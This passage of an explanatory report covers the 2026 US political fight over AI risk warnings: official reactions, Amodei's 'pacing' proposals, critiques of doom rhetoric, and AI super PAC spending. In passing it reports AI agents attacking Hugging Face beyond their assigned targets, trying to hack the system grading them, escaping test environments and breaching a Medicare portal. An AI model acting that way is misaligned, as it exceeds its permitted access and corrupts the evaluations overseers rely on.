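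### Legislators and chief executives respond

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, who a year earlier had tried to stop the states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. That week the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place, according to Fortune (2026).

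How bipartisan this was depends on who is counted. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the thread with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support the same bill. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, found that dozens of members of Congress had called for action, but that most were Democrats. Cruz's remark was striking for a Republican, but it did not commit him to anything.

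On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Coxon's former chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minor, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and more ability might be able to take over the entire internet.

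He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because such agreements can be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. He had opposed a pause in 2023, he wrote, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, and experimenting on them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

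The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed about the danger, but Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It is unclear how far Coxon prompted the essay, because the idea of pacing was already in circulation. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development.

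Sam Altman agreed with him, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk also responded favourably. The media scholar Dave Karpf did not object to slowing down, but asked who should be in charge of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepted that competition was producing dangerous results, and saw this as a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

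### "Psyop" and "hoax"

By then a different response to Coxon was spreading, which questioned his motives. Parker Thayer, a researcher who tracks political funding, called the thread "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Musk replied that someone had long been preparing the ground for "this psy op", a military term for an operation to manipulate opinion. Days later, he welcomed Amodei's essay. Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

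David Sacks and his fellow hosts of the *All-In* podcast took up the same idea. According to Basu, they suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. In mentioning open-source AI, they presumably meant that the big laboratories wanted rules that would hold back free competitors.

The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Coxon arranged press coverage and sympathisers shared his posts quickly, which is usual when people want a resignation noticed. None of this shows that he was lying about what his colleagues believed, and several of them said openly that he was not.

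Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, rejected Coxon's warning without attacking him personally, a distinction few other critics drew as carefully that week. He called talk of extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy and argued that Coxon had never explained how a hostile and very intelligent machine would get from wanting to harm people to killing everyone. But he also defended Coxon against what he called lies about Coxon's time at Anthropic and against the unproven charge that Coxon was a Democratic operative. He thought the thread was useful because it showed what people at the two companies were thinking.

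On Monday 14 September Trump joined in with a series of posts on Truth Social. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and named himself the "Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at the *All-In* hosts' conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told thousands of investors and executives that "the robots will not be taking over".

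Trump's use of the word "hoax" is hard to reconcile with his boast that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. If only a strong president can stop an AI company from doing bad things, then AI is dangerous and the argument is about who should control it.

### The administration's reasons

The administration's main reason for its position was competition with China. Trump holds that limits on American AI would let China overtake the United States, and wrote that China was the only party happy about what he called the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical account, observes that once an administration treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowdown as a danger in itself. Amodei had already argued that the companies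 could coordinate without giving up the American lead, but he did not show that China would agree to anything, and he conceded that compliance would be hard to check. A person could agree with Trump about China and still think that AI might escape human control.

Growth was another reason. Data centres, chip factories and power stations are visible signs of investment, and AI companies had helped push up the stock market. Basu thought Trump had come to see the boom as his own achievement and the safety campaign as an attempt to take it from him. That is a reporter's judgement of his motives, but Trump did attack critics of AI and of data centres together, as though they were one movement.

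He also distrusted the people giving the warning, noting that those who wanted guardrails on AI had also warned about climate change. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice President Vance also questioned why AI firms suddenly wanted to be reined in, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

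It is fair to ask why the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI would want regulation, but Trump and his Silicon Valley allies gave incompatible answers. In Trump's version, regulation would ruin their companies, so they must be foolish to ask for it. In the version Ough sets out, they are being clever, because regulation would price out smaller rivals. Neither version allows for a company that fears the technology but may be unwilling to slow down alone, and so may want a rule that binds its rivals too. Amodei says this is his position, though such a rule would also suit a company that is ahead.

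### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The attack soon had a named target, effective altruism. A Pentagon account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) had to explain to readers what the movement was. On 17 September, Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that such posts were part of an administration campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

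There was some basis for the choice of target. The movement had funded safety work, and *Time* had found close ties between it and Anthropic's early staff and backers. But neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, identifies as an effective altruist. Coefficient Giving had also reportedly given $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which was not in dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before the resignation, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut ties with the company because it refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The Pentagon may therefore have been using Coxon's resignation to continue that dispute.

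The campaign continued through the month. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) described officials and executives competing to become the president's new AI czar after he called for an "AI Force". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quoted critics who saw the whole subject as a distraction from growing public concern. On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that people around Trump were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism", which he had warned against in January.

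### The accord

Some in the government disagreed with the posts. On 15 September Raw Story summarised a report in *The Atlantic* that AI had divided the cabinet. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed open to regulation, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not want the federal government to interfere.

On 29 September the companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind. Safety advocates had used the word for machines far more capable than people, which they wanted governments to prohibit. If the new usage catches on, a call to ban superintelligence may sound to many Americans like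 a call to ban chatbots.

The causes of these events are mostly guesswork, though the dates are certain. Coxon's thread clearly prompted some of what followed, since Hubinger replied to it and Amodei discussed it on television. It is much less clear that the thread produced the accord. The accord led to outside audits of AI companies, but the 2023 pause letter and the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June had already asked for audits. Anthropic had also offered to admit outside evaluators two days before Trump's posts. At most, the resignation sped up the adoption of ideas that others had already proposed.

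Trump's reasons for signing are harder still to establish. Officials who favoured regulation may have persuaded him. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that Bessent would sit on the new body, which the director of national intelligence was to lead. But Vance, who had just cast doubt on the companies' motives, would sit on it too. Trump had also met Altman in Dallas the week before the "hoax" posts, though an anonymous source told the Associated Press only that the meeting took place. Perhaps the White House wanted to calm voters before the midterm elections, or to give Congress less reason to pass a binding law. Both motives are plausible, but the order of events alone cannot confirm either.

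These events show that a government that ridicules a warning can still act on it. Trump's allies ridiculed people (doomers, effective altruists and Amodei), while the accord dealt with what companies do. An official could therefore support outside audits without conceding that the people who had asked for them were right. But Coxon's warning also had advantages that most warnings lack. Colleagues confirmed it within hours, the heads of rival companies endorsed part of it, and people could cite the hacking incidents as concrete examples. A lone researcher warning of an unfamiliar risk with weak data would have none of these advantages, and might find it much harder to be taken seriously after the same ridicule.

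The language did not soften after the signing. In *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, published in a conservative magazine on 9 October, Kyrylenko (2026) objected that ambitions for technology do not override constitutional rights. Writers who held no office were also growing angrier. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) called the psychologist's public writing on AI "dishonorable". In November, Amodei (2026) was still asking for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for it alongside steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

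Officials continued to work on the accord. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six included the company that Trump's allies had attacked throughout September and the one whose head had agreed with Trump on speakerphone. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

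## The view that exaggerated warnings provoked the backlash

Several critics of the September 2026 alarm accepted that AI is dangerous but objected to how people warned about it. Marcus wrote that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the ten days of conversation that began with Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible". If critics like these are right, safety advocates helped provoke the hostility towards them.

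The full argument is that warnings went beyond the evidence, some advocates proposed extreme remedies, the predicted disasters did not happen, and people therefore gave less credit to later warnings, including good ones. No single writer makes the whole argument, and each step needs its own evidence, because the first two could be true even if the last is false.

### The technopanic argument

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, May 2024) makes the fullest case for the first two steps. It uses the word "technopanic" for "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new technologies. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher, and the other two work for think tanks that favour light regulation. All three concede that algorithms "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue calmly. They object to "threat inflation", by which they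 mean frightening voters and politicians into drastic measures.

Proponents of this view cite several examples. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the pause letter, told an interviewer that he kept wondering how old his baby son would get. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" and, by their account, suggested that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in a 2019 talk that preventing a catastrophe might take mass surveillance, perhaps with a camera necklace for every citizen. The press had reason to print such statements. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that a feature on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases.

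The primer also cites interviews with early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect an apocalypse. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The public could easily have thought these experts were more frightened than they were.

The third step relies on historical examples. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, treats alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, but it now holds eight billion. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues add the example of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1951 thought human life might end before the close of the century unless a single government controlled all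 the major weapons.

Famine is an awkward example of a false alarm. After 1964, plant breeders and governments raised harvests with new varieties of wheat and rice, partly because they too expected people to starve. A warning that leads to precautions can look foolish afterwards because the precautions worked. CSIS also counts a 2019 prediction about the next pandemic among its false alarms, although a pandemic that killed millions began within months.

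The fourth step can happen even if listeners are rational. Suppose one new AI system in ten is dangerous. If a group warns about nine in ten of the dangerous systems and one in ten of the harmless ones, a system it warns about has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If it instead warns about eight in ten of the harmless ones, the chance is only 11%, barely above the original 10%. A sensible listener would then learn to ignore the group, even when it was right.

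Such a loss of trust could also hurt people who warn of ordinary failures. After an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the breach showed the real danger was mundane, and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making it worse. But an AI agent breaking into a government system is also fairly close to what safety advocates had been warning about.

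The primer's own figures do not show advocates losing credibility. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023, after the two open letters. Legislators had introduced more than 90 AI bills by the middle of 2023, and nearly 600 in the states alone by April 2024. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complained that the warnings worked too well, but even that is hard to establish, because the poll they find most insightful came out in February 2023, before either letter appeared. In that poll, by Monmouth University, worry about AI as a threat to humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. They also expected the alarm to fade as people got used to the technology, but two years later Coxon's thread drew a far larger audience than earlier resignations had.

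The hostility also began before predictions had failed. Andreessen published his manifesto seven months after the pause letter, and Republican distrust of "AI safety" grew largely out of quarrels over the politics of chatbots. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, attributes much of the September reaction to amplification by industry insiders and political groups. Exaggerated warnings may have given them better material, but showing that exaggeration caused the backlash would require evidence that people who heard failed warnings trusted later ones less. Neither the primer nor the CSIS commentary offers any.

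### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

Critics often treat OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as the first false alarm of the present era. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

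Many headlines reduced this to an AI that was too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results. The company released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the original in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

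The delay probably prevented little harm, since the copy from Brown had been available for more than two months without obvious ill effects. But OpenAI was more wrong about the timing than about the kind of misuse. In May 2024 it reported that propagandists in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later, far better models to write posts and articles, though these reached few people. The 2019 warning was early and hedged, but people remember it as a definite claim of immediate danger. OpenAI is partly to blame for that, because withholding a product as a danger to the public was likely to produce alarming headlines.

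### Airstrikes in *Time*

Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, published on 29 March 2023, is the critics' best example of an extreme remedy. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted governments to agree to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, limit the computing power anyone could use and track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

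Within two days *Vice* had the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". The headline was partly fair, because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, attributed Yudkowsky's proposal to doomers in general, writing that they are everywhere "and they want to start blowing up stuff". Both the headline and Haldar left out that Yudkowsky was describing how governments should enforce an international agreement, with airstrikes as the last resort.

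Haldar also objects that a body with the power to enforce a ban could go on to forbid other technologies. It would have to inspect data centres everywhere, then chip factories, and finally look for unexplained use of electricity. This objection doesn't depend on how anyone retold the article, and advocates of a treaty need an answer to it however mildly they put their proposal.

No government adopted the plan, and nobody has yet built the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, so his forecast remains untested. Critics still attack the article. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues put it first in their list of extreme rhetoric, though they acknowledge that people worried about extinction differ in how far they would go.

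Yudkowsky poorly represents the others who warn about AI risk. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey cannot show that these researchers are right, but refuting Yudkowsky's near-certainty does not refute those who put the risk at 10%.

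### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, seven years after the similar decision over GPT-2, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Dario Amodei had a part in both decisions, first as a co-author of GPT-2 and later as head of Anthropic. Some people called the restriction hype, understandably, because describing a product as too powerful to sell helps to promote the company that made it.

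On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Critics can take the quick release as a sign that the danger was never very great. Anthropic can answer that the two-month delay gave the selected organisations a head start and its own engineers time to build the safeguards. Neither side can show what would have happened if Mythos had been available to everyone in April. The general worry about hacking became harder to dismiss over the summer, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into real computer systems, but those incidents do not show how dangerous Mythos itself was.

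### What a quiet year shows

Low-probability warnings are hard to judge even when nobody takes precautions. Evan Hubinger treats a 10% risk of extinction as a minimum. Spread evenly over a decade, that risk is about 1% a year, so someone who believes in it should expect almost every year to pass without a catastrophe. A listener who starts out thinking that a 10% risk per decade and no risk at all are equally likely should learn little from those years. The listener's probability for the 10% risk should fall from 50% to 49.7% after one year without a catastrophe, and to about 47% after ten.

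This arithmetic protects careless forecasters as much as honest ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number because there are too many considerations to keep in one's head. If ten uneventful years can barely lower an estimate, experience can't do much to support it either. Predictions with dates, or about smaller events along the way, are easier to check.

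People can also agree in advance on what would count as evidence against their views. Valentine (2025) proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that safety advocates on LessWrong should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in June 2025. Valentine suspected that their talk resembled a Shepard tone, which seems to rise for ever but actually loops. The test is vague, as Valentine admits, and events may already have overtaken it, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face thirteen months after the post. Still, few people on any side of the argument have offered to reconsider by a fixed date.

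### Violence and the language of doom

A more serious charge is that apocalyptic language gets people hurt. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reports that in 2026 prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with throwing an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document, which suggested he was worried about existential threats. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering a health insurance executive.

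Other incidents are harder to connect with fear of extinction. Two days after the attack, two people allegedly fired a gun near Altman's home. Police released the first suspects and were still investigating when Gizmodo published its article. Someone also shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre, possibly out of anger about the data centre itself.

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, linked the attack on Altman's home to public rhetoric. He told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Gizmodo replied that AI executives had spread the same ideas. Altman, for instance, said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", so if public warnings influenced Moreno-Gama, Altman's may have been among them.

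The attack came after years of warnings, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it. The document is better evidence because it suggests what the attacker feared, though it cannot show where he picked up the fear or whether he would have attacked somebody over another cause. Millions of people heard the same warnings and did nothing violent. Even so, somebody who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could come to see violence as self-defence, so advocates have good reason to rule it out explicitly. Hoel's suggestion of vandalism did the opposite. The pause letter and the later call to prohibit superintelligence, by contrast, asked companies and governments to act, and neither invited readers to act on their own. Whether the warnings are true is a separate question, since a true warning can also move someone to violence.

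### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted stories of AI catastrophe in print since 2018. His main complaint, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), is that people who fear extinction start from a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". Each added assumption makes such an argument less likely to hold. If an argument needs five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, there is only about a 33% chance that all five hold.

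On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, challenged Pinker to a public debate. "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," he wrote on X. He accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, including claims that people who fear AI do so only because they are male and that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles".

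In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, but asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. The distinction is sound, though Pinker had not always kept to it. In a 2023 statement, he accused a whole community of "a bad epistemic habit" and said it shared members with the rationalist and effective altruist movements, in which Alexander is a leading figure.

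Their main disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In his view, a machine that is brilliant at mathematics would still have to run slow experiments to design a new disease. Alexander answered that he needs no theory of intelligence, because GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass humans. He added that abilities tend to rise together in people, other animals and AI models, so the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

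He also reviewed Pinker's predictions. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". If people should lose credibility for failed predictions, they should lose as much for false reassurances as for false alarms. But Pinker's mistakes were about how capable AI would become. He could accept every correction and still deny that a more capable machine would want to kill anyone or manage to do it.

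Much of the exchange was about manners. Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought it would be satisfying to read Pinker's words back to him on stage, ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence and watch him squirm. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) headed his first section "Really? Really?" and opened with the passage of "AI 2027" in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the year the scenario's authors had thought most likely, was only six weeks away.

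That last point is weaker than it sounds. The killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, and Pinker acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. An uneventful 2027 would count against their forecast of how fast AI advances, but it would be little evidence of what a superintelligent AI would do. Pinker is more convincing when he calls such odds "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a mock verdict on the exchange written in Rand's voice. Robbins found that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it, and that neither wants to ban it.

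## The charge that the other side is a paid campaign

Many people in the AI safety debate assume that somebody is paying their opponents. Allies of the AI industry attribute alarm about AI to a few rich donors and to companies that want rules to keep out competitors. Safety advocates attribute the backlash to investors who want as few rules as possible. Pinker, by contrast, thinks Alexander is wrong about AI but has praised his integrity.

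To support this charge, a critic has to show that money changed hands, that it changed what people said, and that what they said changed what voters or politicians thought. The first is the easiest to show. A donor who pays the salaries of people who already agree with him helps their view reach more people, but he did not create it.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, made the best-known accusation against safety advocates in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a co-author of the technopanic primer, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She estimates that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into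 work on existential risk from AI. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

Much of the money is a matter of public record. In 2019 Moskovitz's foundation gave $55 million to start the Georgetown University think tank where Helen Toner works. The foundation has also paid for fellowships at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and it supports the centre for AI journalism that employs Justen and places reporters in newsrooms. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. A member of Congress whose AI adviser is a Horizon fellow has good reason to want to know who pays the adviser.

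But some of the $1 billion paid for technical research rather than publicity, including research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement that the funding produced "top down". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it is "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. Weiss-Blatt's own map includes university laboratories and blogs that share a vocabulary but do not necessarily work together.

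Sacks cited a survey as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. The figures match an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025. In the same survey, the share was 40% in Canada, 36% in the Netherlands and 80% in Indonesia. An American publicity campaign does not easily explain Dutch opinion. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

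### The regulatory capture argument

A month earlier, Sacks had accused a company, Anthropic, of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry or a single firm bends regulation to its own advantage. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on 14 October 2025, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei also rejected the charge, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

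Sacks had a familiar mechanism in mind. Some costs of regulation hardly depend on a company's size. If a yearly safety audit cost $5 million, it would add 5% to a company's AI budget of $100 million, but only 0.5% to a budget of $1 billion. A large company might gladly accept the audit because it hurts smaller rivals more. Whether a particular law works this way depends on whom it covers. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few startups would face them.

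Marc Andreessen made the argument more carefully in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers because they could then profit from selling it illegally. Andreessen thought AI had both kinds of campaigner, so some of the alarm could be sincere and still profit other people.

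Alexander has the best evidence that the company leaders are sincere. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity in October 2013, in a recorded debate with Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he was already worrying in public about an arms race and hoping that companies could cooperate. He can hardly have invented these fears to protect a company he had not yet founded. People who gave up money to leave AI companies say much the same things. (Yann LeCun, who is not worried, now runs a $3 billion AI company, so financial interest doesn't always favour alarm.)

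This evidence bears more on Amodei's beliefs than on his proposals. Someone can sincerely fear a technology and still, without much noticing, prefer rules that suit his own firm. Some on the left share this suspicion. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own work. He suspected that Anthropic's proposals would constrain hardly anyone, whereas Sacks feared that the rules it wanted would crush its competitors.

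### The industry's super PACs

The industry's opponents can point to even larger political funds on the industry's side. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. A super PAC is an American campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

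Safety advocates also have super PACs. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a personal gift of $1 million from Amodei, as well as gifts of millions of dollars from Anthropic to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections. Such a condition has limited effect because a restricted gift can free other money for campaigning.

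Leading the Future raised more than the safety side, but Fortune (2026) reported that by late June groups that favoured stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million, against $22 million from groups that called themselves "pro-innovation". The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. The two networks spent about two-fifths of their primary money on his race. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

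Fox News reported that Leading the Future had claimed earlier primary victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. But after the Bores race, both networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The table gives some of the main results from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

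| Race | Network and position | Approximate spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
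| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

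AI super PAC support may have done harm in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, and that Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

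Super PACs can inflate their record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake boasted of winning 92% of its races. It had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to the safety side. In *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted that Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs supporters of AI regulation, won all six of its races. They did not say how close those races were, but they conceded that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. It was also a good election for Democrats, so some Republicans whom Leading the Future backed might have lost without its help.

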